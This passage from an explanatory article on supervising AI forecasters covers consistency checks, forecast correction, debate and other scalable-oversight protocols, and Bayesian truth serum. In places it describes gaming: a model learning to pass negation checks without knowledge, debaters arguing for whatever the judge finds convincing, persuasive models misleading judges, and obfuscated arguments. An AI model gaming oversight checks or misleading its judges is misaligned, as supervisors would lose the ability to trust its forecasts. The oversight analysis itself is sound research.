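Their frequentist measure allows for random variation. It imagines an ideal forecaster that simulates the world 400 times for each question and reports how often the event happened. Its forecasts for an event and its negation would rarely add up to exactly 1. The measure for negation is

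violation = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.143. The failure threshold is 0.129, which the ideal forecaster would exceed only about 1% of the time, so the pair fails this test too.

### Chess engines and early language models

Consistency checks can expose mistakes in systems that are far better than people. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning, as even a beginner can see. Yet across 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09% (about 180 positions). In a position from a master-level game, Leela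 gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move its estimate fell to 0%.

Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to maximise the disagreement found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. Supervisors of very good forecasters may likewise have to search for questions that expose mistakes, because random ones rarely will.

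Fluri and colleagues also tested the forecasts of two language models of the time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but GPT-3.5's total was off by more than 20 points in 52.6% of pairs, and GPT-4's in 10.9%. GPT-4 improved much less on a check that linked P(A given B) to P(B given A), where the rate of serious violations fell from 68.6% to 58.8%.

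### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy for forecasters built from eight language models, most of them tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the correlation between each forecaster's arbitrage score and its Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
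|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the frequentist measure, the correlations for all ten rules were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. But the comparison includes at most 14 forecasters, and many share an underlying model. Even if all 14 were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.49 would run from about −0.05 to 0.81.

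Part of the relationship reflects general ability. The models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The conditional rule correlated much more strongly than the exam did, but it was the best of ten rules, so some of its lead may be luck. These correlations also compare forecasters with each other, so they don't show that one forecaster's inconsistent answers are less accurate than its consistent ones.

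### Newer models

Filbry and colleagues tested three models on questions from ForecastBench's June 2026 set, using 30 groups of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, a trader could have made a sure profit in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4.

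The models can evidently apply the rules when they see their earlier answers. A supervisor should therefore ask each question in a separate chat, because in a single chat a model can pass the negation check by subtracting its previous answer from 100%.

Large gaps also appear in a stronger system. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and had it forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions along with related ones. The probabilities it gives an event and its negation should sum to 1. The squared gap between their sum and 1 averaged 0.047, which corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of about 22 percentage points. A minority of very large gaps could account for much of that figure.

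When a question was paired with its negation, averaging ten runs of each reduced the squared gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 100% by 76%. Averaging would have reduced it by 90% if the gaps had been entirely random, so about 85% of the error was random variation between runs. For sets of three or more outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 100%, averaging reduced the squared gap by only 21%, which implies that random variation caused about a quarter of the error. Repeating the questions is therefore an easy way to find out whether a gap reflects a lasting mistake.

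Systems that combine several models can be inconsistent even if each model is consistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists forecasts assembled from different models' answers. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to about 134% for the party of New York's next governor and 71% for emergency declarations by the World Health Organization in 2026.

### Whether correcting forecasts makes them more accurate

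Yuan and colleagues give an example of how a correction can make a forecast worse. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% can't be more likely than winning by at least 1%. The smallest correction moves both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast goes from correct to 5 points off, while the second improves from 20 points off to 15.

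The total squared error falls in both cases, for the same geometric reason that the misfit inequality holds. For rules such as negation and consequence, consistent forecasts form a convex set that includes the truth, so moving to the nearest consistent forecasts reduces the total squared distance to the truth. The actual outcomes are consistent too, so the total Brier score for the group improves whatever happens. But a supervisor usually cares about one question in the group, and the forecast for that question can get worse.

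Models may forecast the generated questions less well than the originals. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations (lower is better). Averaging each original forecast with the one implied by its negation would remove every negation error but would not improve on the originals' accuracy. The averaged forecasts would also score 0.152, which is the mean of the two scores (0.164) minus a quarter of the mean squared gap between the paired forecasts (0.012).

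Paleka and colleagues tried correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for inconsistencies. Its Brier score on news questions was 0.185 before correction, and one round of correcting for negation worsened it to 0.204. After four rounds, the average negation violation had fallen from 0.036 to 0.004, but the Brier score was still 0.201 and conjunction violations had risen from 0.006 to 0.035. Correcting for paraphrases improved the Brier score to about 0.175, and correcting for expected evidence improved it to about 0.172. They conclude that these corrections don't reliably improve accuracy.

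Yuan and colleagues instead trained a model to reconcile forecasts. The model takes GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for about seven related questions at a time and returns a revised probability for each. Its training objective combined the Brier score with penalties for inconsistency and for moving far from the original forecasts. The table shows percentage changes from GPT-5.1's original results, so negative numbers are improvements.

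| Method | Brier score | Sums that miss 100% | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained on repeated runs of one question | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest correction | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
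| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The penalty made the forecasts more consistent but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Showing the model related questions instead of repeated runs of the same one had no detectable effect on accuracy either. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from training on outcomes and from reading GPT-5.1's reasoning, which can help identify the mistaken forecast. Even the lead over a plain average of ten runs was not statistically significant. Some test questions were the same question with different deadlines, so the sample provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

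### Changes in OpenForecaster by rule

Training on outcomes can change a forecaster's consistency even when the training doesn't reward consistency. Chandak and colleagues tested the consistency of OpenForecaster-8B and its base model on questions resolving in 2028 that Paleka and colleagues released. Lower scores mean more consistent forecasts.

| Rule | Arbitrage score before | After | Change | Change in frequentist score |
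|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| All ten rules | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

The largest gains were on simple logical relationships. The conditional rule, which tracked accuracy best in the earlier comparison, showed almost no improvement by the frequentist measure. Results on negation got substantially worse, despite the modest overall improvement. One possible cause is that most yes-or-no questions on forecasting sites resolve No. A model trained on them may learn to give low probabilities to any such question, including a negated one. If so, the model's forecasts for an event and its negation should usually add up to less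 than 100%, which a supervisor could easily check.

### Consistent forecasters that are wrong

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. Suppose a model hasn't learned that a candidate has withdrawn from an election. It gives the candidate a 70% chance of winning the nomination, a 30% chance of not winning it and a 50% chance of becoming president. These forecasts are consistent because they would all make sense if the candidate were still running. A model that underestimates AI progress on every question can also pass.

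Uninformative forecasts also pass many checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules. It satisfies seven of their ten rules in all. It fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 but it forecasts 0.5 for both events happening. A model therefore can't pass the conditional rule just by staying close to 50%, which may partly explain why that rule tracked accuracy better than the negation rule did.

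Training a model on the checks makes them easier to game. The model could learn to turn every negated question back into its positive form, forecast that, and subtract the result from 100%. It would then pass the negation check without knowing anything more about the event. Fluri and colleagues tried a similar method, telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

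### Using the checks

Consistency checks are safest when used as warnings. A supervisor can run them with fresh questions on every new version of a model and investigate any rule on which the model has become worse. The supervisor should keep a separate score for each rule, because an average would have hidden OpenForecaster's problem with negation. The supervisor shouldn't treat a good result as evidence of accuracy, especially if developers have trained the model on the same rules.

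The checks can also help supervisors decide which forecasts to examine. If a model gives a bank a 3% chance of failing this year and a 2% chance of failing within three years, a supervisor should read the reasoning behind both. One of the answers may rest on a misread deadline or an outdated article, which the supervisor can correct without knowing the true probability. Large inconsistencies that persist over several runs deserve attention first. Supervisors should also review a random sample of the forecasts that pass, because the checks can't detect a mistake that is consistent across related forecasts. If a forecast has no useful related questions, the supervisor has to examine the arguments for it instead.

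A consistency penalty can also be added to the training reward. The true probabilities satisfy every consistency rule, so adding the penalty to the Brier score doesn't change which forecasts have the best expected reward. But the penalty shouldn't replace the Brier score. If an event has a 10% chance, forecasts of 50% for the event and 50% for its negation incur no penalty, while much better forecasts of 10% and 85% do.

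The penalty can be computed without knowing outcomes. Yuan and colleagues applied it to all the generated questions but computed the Brier score only on the original ones. A supervisor could apply the penalty now to questions about 2028, but the accuracy of those forecasts would still depend on what the model had learned from resolved questions. Supervisors should keep at least one demanding rule, such as the conditional one, out of training so that they can still use violations of it as a warning.

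## Using debate to examine forecasts

When a forecast has no useful related questions to check it against, the supervisor can ask a second model to attack the reasoning behind it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two models compete in a zero-sum debate, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

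Suppose Alice tells a judge how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them but can add, so Alice also has to give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge can then settle the dispute by checking whether that number is prime.

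Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that received only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing models chose the pixels.

### What changes for forecasts

A debate about a forecast can't end with a fact that the judge can check, as the debate about primes does, because the event hasn't happened yet. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debating a forecast is like debating how the coin is weighted before anyone tosses it. Neither side knows the answer, both may be honest, and they may disagree only about whether the probability is 20% or 35%.

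*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the question of whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when statements are hard to fact-check. Only some of the statements in a forecast are easy to check. A judge can check what an article says, when it appeared and whether the arithmetic is right, but not how much weight the article deserves.

In the original game, a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments. This rule works badly when a forecast combines many weak clues. Suppose an event starts with a probability of 20%, and each of ten independent clues multiplies its odds by 1.2. The forecast is then 61%. If the opponent refutes one clue, the forecast should fall only to 56%, so the judge would be wrong to reject it. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point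 only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

A judge can also overestimate the probability of a plausible story. If an outcome requires five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is only 33%, even though each step sounds likely. Irving and colleagues describe, but do not solve, a similar problem in debates about random processes, where a dishonest debater can choose chance events that look plausible one at a time but are extremely unlikely together. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later presented protocols that also cover systems with randomness.

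### A debate over the Iran question

The trained Qwen model gave a forecast of 0.20 on the question about a meeting between Trump and Iran, and Claude gave 0.35. Suppose the two models had debated the question. The articles below are the ones they found, but the other numbers are invented.

1. The judge reads the question and its resolution criteria, and records a probability of 0.30 before seeing either forecast.
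2. Both models submit their forecasts at the same time, with dated sources. Qwen cites the April article about negotiations through intermediaries, and Claude cites the February report of indirect talks in Oman. The judge opens both to check that they support the claims. The talks are more recent than the judge had realised, so the judge moves to 0.33.
3. The models challenge each other's base rates. Claude says that 40% of comparable talks led to a meeting between leaders. Qwen replies that this figure covers six months, while the question covers nineteen days. If the chance is the same every day, 40% over 180 days is only about 5% over nineteen. Claude answers that the chance is higher than usual while talks are under way. The judge moves to 0.27.
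4. The models break the event into causal steps. Both give a 50% chance that the talks will get far enough for a meeting by 30 June. If they do, Claude gives a 70% chance that Trump attends in person and Qwen gives 40%, which produces their forecasts of 0.35 and 0.20. The judge settles on 50% for this step and ends at 0.25.

The last step shows that the whole disagreement is about whether Trump would attend. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts a model for such points directly. Each point must be a neutral factual question with two contradictory premises, one for each side.

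Spotting the mismatch between six months and nineteen days takes care but no forecasting skill, so a judge who is a poor forecaster can still use it. Recording the judge's probability after each step shows which arguments changed it and whether it is settling. Irving and colleagues say the debate isn't working if the last statement still swings the judge from one side to the other.

No meeting took place, so lowering the forecast improved the judge's Brier score from 0.09 to 0.0625. A bad argument that lowered the forecast would also have improved the score.

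### Rewarding the debaters

The simplest method is to reward the debater that the judge prefers. This reward is available immediately, even for questions about 2040, but it encourages debaters to argue for whatever the judge finds convincing. If the true probability is 0.20 and the judge leans towards 0.35, a debater does better by arguing for 0.35.

Human readers seem to be unreliable judges of forecasting arguments. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied the written explanations of people in forecasting tournaments. Human ratings tracked accuracy less consistently than the researchers' text-based measures, and the raters gave too much weight to length. A model that learned to persuade such raters would probably learn to write longer arguments.

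On resolved questions, the supervisor can use the outcome to decide which debater wins, but it would be a mistake to give the win to the debater whose forecast was closer to the outcome. If an event's true probability is 0.20, a debater who says 0.05 beats an opponent who honestly says 0.20 whenever the event doesn't happen, which is four times out of five. Like standard GRPO, this rule ignores the size of wins and losses.

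A better reward is the improvement in the judge's Brier score that follows a debater's statement. If the statement moves the judge from j₀ to j₁ and the true probability is p, the expected reward is

(j₀ − p)² − (j₁ − p)²

This is highest when j₁ = p. The table shows the reward for moving a judge who starts at 0.30, when p is 0.20.

| | Judge moves to 0.20 | Judge moves to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Event does not happen (80%) | +0.050 | +0.088 |
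| Event happens (20%) | −0.150 | −0.413 |
| Average | +0.010 | −0.013 |

The honest debater can still lose on any single question, but misleading the judge no longer increases a debater's average reward. The rewards for successive statements add up to the judge's total improvement, so a debater is also rewarded for undoing the damage from a misleading statement.

A weakness of this reward is that it depends on the judge's final forecast and not on whether the debater argues honestly. If the judge overreacts to dramatic news, the debater gets the highest reward by playing it down. The supervisor should therefore penalise false statements about the evidence separately. Debaters trained on resolved questions would also have to behave the same way on open ones, where nobody can compute the reward in time.

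### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime, and a quick test shows that it isn't. To defend her claim, she divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, which is infeasible if it is large enough. Her opponent, Bob, can't point to the error, so he loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A similar problem could arise in a debate about a forecast that depends on forty assumptions, one of them badly wrong.

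*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they break that subclaim down further. At the last step, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

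Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is zero because she can't locate the false subclaim either.

The protocol guarantees that a dishonest prover gains almost nothing on average from claims she gets wrong, provided the estimator can use somewhat more computing power than she does. It also guarantees that an honest prover can win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim in a stable argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim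 that most studies support it has ρ = 4. An argument that needs all five of its steps to be true has ρ = 5.

Stability has a price. With d levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is only 1/256 for ρ = 4 and three levels. The estimator's computing needs also grow exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so Alice can use only a few at a time. (An earlier version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which the current version, from July 2026, corrects.)

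These guarantees apply to questions that already have a correct answer, and they require a person who can settle the smallest claims. Some parts of a forecast meet these conditions, such as whether mediators ran the talks in April, but no person can look up whether Trump has a 40% chance of attending. A supervisor could replace some claims of this second kind with events that resolve early, such as whether the White House announces a trip by 20 June, and use the outcomes to settle them, although the theory doesn't cover this variant.

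### Predicting the judge's final belief

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) suggested training a model to predict what a human judge would believe after hearing all the arguments. This predictor estimates the probability the judge will eventually assign, and an adversary model then looks for the argument that would move the judge furthest from that estimate. These two steps repeat until the estimate stops changing. The supervisor then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

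In the Iran example, the predictor might begin at 0.30. The adversary raises the point about six months and nineteen days, and the judge's estimate falls to 0.22. The predictor learns to expect this, so the adversary has to look for an argument that would move the judge away from 0.22. The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event being traded. If the price is stable even though the trader could profit by moving it, the price already reflects everything the trader could do.

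Hubinger's method requires the adversary to care only about its next argument, because an adversary that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces. The judge's final belief should take account of every persuasive argument, including ones that neither debater would have made in a two-sided debate. A commenter on the proposal replied that the method is less powerful than debate in another way. The predictor learns what the judge would think after reading a limited number of arguments, whereas a debate of the same length can in theory settle a question that depends on exponentially many.

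The main problem for forecasting is that training never uses the actual outcome. If a judge would still put the probability at 0.35 after hearing everything, and the true probability is 0.20, the predictor scores best by answering 0.35. Another commenter made the same point more generally, that a judge who has stopped changing their mind isn't necessarily right. The method could be useful for learning what a well-informed supervisor would think, but it can't produce a forecaster better than that supervisor.

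### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. Debaters argued over questions about a short story that they could read and the judge could not, or could read only briefly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate in 2022, while Michael and colleagues found one in 2023. The 2023 debates ran longer, and the judges could ask questions but had no access to the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) also found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text.

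In these experiments, a debater could win by quoting a passage that the judge hadn't seen. Judges of forecasts, by contrast, can usually read the same news as the model but may still not know what it implies. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. Debate did better on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. But this comparison handicaps consultancy, since half of the consultants have to defend a false answer.

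Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that handicap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of the model, the critic, was free to agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

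| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not statistically significant. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, especially because the three pairings where debate helped also involved the most capable models. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

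The judge must be able to check the critic's claims, which is harder in forecasting than in programming. A judge can test a claim that some input will break a program by running the program on that input, but has no comparable test for a claim that a forecast puts too much weight on one poll. The critic must also be better than the judge at telling good forecasts from bad ones, and the supervisor can at least test this in advance on resolved questions.

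### Debate that improves the forecast itself

Most studies of debate in forecasting have no judge. Several models exchange arguments, revise their forecasts and combine them. This can produce a more accurate forecast, but it doesn't show whether a weaker supervisor could tell a good forecast from a bad one.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested groups of three models on 202 Metaculus questions. Each model made a forecast, read the whole group's forecasts and reasoning, and updated its own forecast. The group's forecast was the median. The table shows the log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

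| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion among different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) improved their forecasts by about 4%, while discussion among copies of one model produced no improvement. The evidence is weak because the only significant result would not remain significant after a standard correction for four tests. The study also can't show whether giving models different information helps, since the information supplied didn't itself improve their forecasts.

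Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined that issue more closely in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. They gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini up to 20 documents per question. In a standard debate, every copy read all the documents and saw the others' forecasts. In their own system, InfoDelphi, all three copies read the most relevant half, and each also got a private share of the rest. The copies exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not probabilities. The table shows Brier scores on 250 Polymarket questions and 231 questions from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark.

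| Method | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, probabilities shared | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Same documents, probabilities hidden | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Divided documents, probabilities hidden | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| Same forecast for every question | 0.178 | 0.229 |

The last row shows a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes. Nobody would know that share exactly in advance, but scoring worse than this forecast on both sets is still a poor result for standard debate. A final correction that pulls forecasts towards 30% improved InfoDelphi's scores further, to 0.158 and 0.201.

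Li and colleagues credit most of the gain to dividing the documents among the models, but the cause appears to differ between the two benchmarks. Hiding the models' probabilities from each other was enough to produce nearly the whole improvement on Polymarket but almost none on FutureX, where the improvement came from dividing the documents. Both changes make it harder for the models to copy each other. When all three copies read the same documents and shared probabilities, a single round of discussion removed about three quarters of their disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. The discussion added less than the preparation before it. With divided documents and no discussion, the average forecast already scored 0.170 on Polymarket.

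Another approach turns the arguments into a calculation that people can inspect. In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) have each model build a tree of arguments for and against an event, following earlier work such as *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022). Every argument has a score between 0 and 1. Supporting arguments with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 combine to 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88, and opposing arguments combine in the same way. The difference between the two combined scores is the fraction of the way the forecast moves from its starting value towards 1 if the support is stronger, or towards 0 if the opposition is stronger.

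The system then merges the trees, averaging the scores of similar arguments. In one of the paper's examples, both trees start at 0.5, and the formula gives a forecast of 0.80 for the first and 0.29 for the second. The merged tree gives 0.66, above their average of 0.55, because the system combines the two models' similar objections into one but counts their different supporting arguments separately. The forecast depends on which arguments the system treats as similar, and a judge can see and dispute that decision.

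Gorur and colleagues tested the method with six language models on two forecasting datasets. They found that combining models can improve accuracy, especially with three models. The trees show why a forecast has a certain value. However, the scores in them are the models' own estimates, and the formula does not ensure that the result is calibrated.

### How debate can make a judge worse

A persuasive model can lead a judge away from the truth. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses a judge who treats each message as evidence, and finds that debate helps if the debaters are more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this condition with people who discussed factual claims with language models. When people weren't confident in their initial answer,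 the models were equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or for a falsehood. The truth had an advantage only when people were already confident in it. People were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. A judge who initially gives an event a 30% chance isn't confident either way, so the truth may have little advantage in debates about forecasts too.

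Judges can also be too hard to persuade. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a prior belief and then had it judge debates. Debate made the model more accurate when its prior belief was correct and less accurate when that belief was wrong. The two effects cancelled out, so an average over all the questions would have hidden both.

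A judge who gives too much weight to their own view can make a good forecast worse. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the judge's have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the two are independent. The model's expected squared error is 0.0025. If the judge cautiously splits the difference between the two forecasts, the expected squared error rises to 0.25 × 0.0025 + 0.25 × 0.0225 = 0.00625, two and a half times as large. The best combination gives the judge's view a weight of only 10%, and any weight above 20% is worse than accepting the model's forecast.

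Finally, both debaters may make the same mistake. If neither model had found the April article, both could have argued from information about the talks that was months out of date. The judge would then have become more confident in the basic facts because the models agreed on them. Using different models with separate searches reduces this risk, but they may still have learned the same mistaken assumptions from similar training data.

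### A test on resolved questions

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment on whether debate helps a judge assess forecasts from a model that forecasts better than the judge. The experiments with weaker judges use problems that already have answers, and the forecasting studies have no weaker judge. A supervisor could run the missing test as follows:

1. Choose questions that resolved after the release of every model involved, and give the models a news archive that ends on the forecast date.
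2. Confirm on separate questions that the forecaster has a clearly better Brier score than the judge.
3. Have fresh copies of the judge forecast each question under five conditions: alone, with the forecaster's probability, with its probability and argument, with a critique added, and after a full debate.
4. Keep the total length of the arguments the same in the last three conditions, because longer explanations may win by length alone.
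5. Use a copy of the forecaster as the critic on half of the questions, and a different model with its own search results on the other half.

An evaluation of debate has to compare the judge's final Brier score with the forecaster's score as well as the unaided judge's. Debate could improve a judge's score from 0.20 to 0.17 while the forecaster alone scores 0.15. In that case, the supervisor would have done better to use the forecast unchanged. As in the comparison between models and people, detecting an average improvement of 0.01 would take about 780 independent questions.

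The supervisor can get a faster answer by planting errors. On a random half of the questions, the forecaster would work from an altered archive, such as one where a key article is missing or a deadline is a month late. The judge would then say whether each forecast came from an altered archive. The supervisor already knows which archives were altered, so they can score the judge without waiting for the event, and luck in the outcomes adds no noise. Detecting a rise in the judge's accuracy from 50% to 60% would take about 385 questions per condition. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the supervisor would need both parts of the test.

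If judges can detect planted errors but can't improve on the forecaster's probabilities, the supervisor should use debate only to decide which forecasts to send back for more research. The forecaster would recheck the disputed evidence and submit a new probability without using the judge's estimate.

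## Questions that never resolve and forecasts that change events

Some questions never get an outcome that can serve as a training label, because the answer is decades away or concerns something that didn't happen. Outcomes also can't serve as labels when publishing a forecast changes the result that the supervisor will use to score it.

### Conditional and causal questions

The supervisor can score a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a recession if a tax bill passes, only if the condition is met. Honest forecasts still get the best expected score, as long as the forecasts don't affect whether the bill passes. But if each condition has a 10% chance of being met, a test that needs 780 scored questions has to start with about 7,800.

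Models may also be worse at conditional questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in tests around late 2025 that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead about causes, as in the earlier example of an election during a bad economy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who thinks mandates save lives may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Suppose a severe and a mild wave are equally likely, with these invented probabilities:

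| | Chance of a mandate | Chance of high deaths with a mandate | Chance of high deaths without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe wave | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Mild wave | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The mandate lowers the chance of high deaths by 20 points in either wave. But most mandates come during severe waves, so the chance of high deaths given a mandate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%. Without one, it is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. A model trained on outcomes would correctly learn to answer 58% and 42%, but a supervisor who took the difference as the effect of the policy would wrongly conclude that mandates raise the chance of high deaths by 16 points.

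One solution is to ask for a separate forecast for each kind of wave and compare forecasts only within the same kind. Alexander notes that an AI forecaster could do this for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works, and leaving out an important factor that affects both the policy and the outcome would still bias the answer. If the supervisor controls the policy, they can instead choose it at random in some cases, which removes the link between the policy and the severity of the wave.

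### Bayesian truth serum

When there will be no outcome, the supervisor can score forecasters against each other. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a method called Bayesian truth serum, in which each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for the answer = log(actual share / average predicted share)

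The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of respondents say that a policy worked, but the average prediction was that 20% would. Everyone who gave that answer earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. If the average prediction for the opposite answer was 80%, people who gave it earn ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Respondents also earn points for accurately predicting the share of people who give each answer.

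The method works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the policy worked will usually expect that opinion to be more common than other people predict, so they can expect to score best by giving it honestly. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in a large group, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs and that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study which found that the method made people more honest in online surveys.

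An honest answer can still be wrong. The method is also of little use with copies of a single model. If all the copies give the same answer and expect the others to give it too, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and every copy scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Reciprocal scoring

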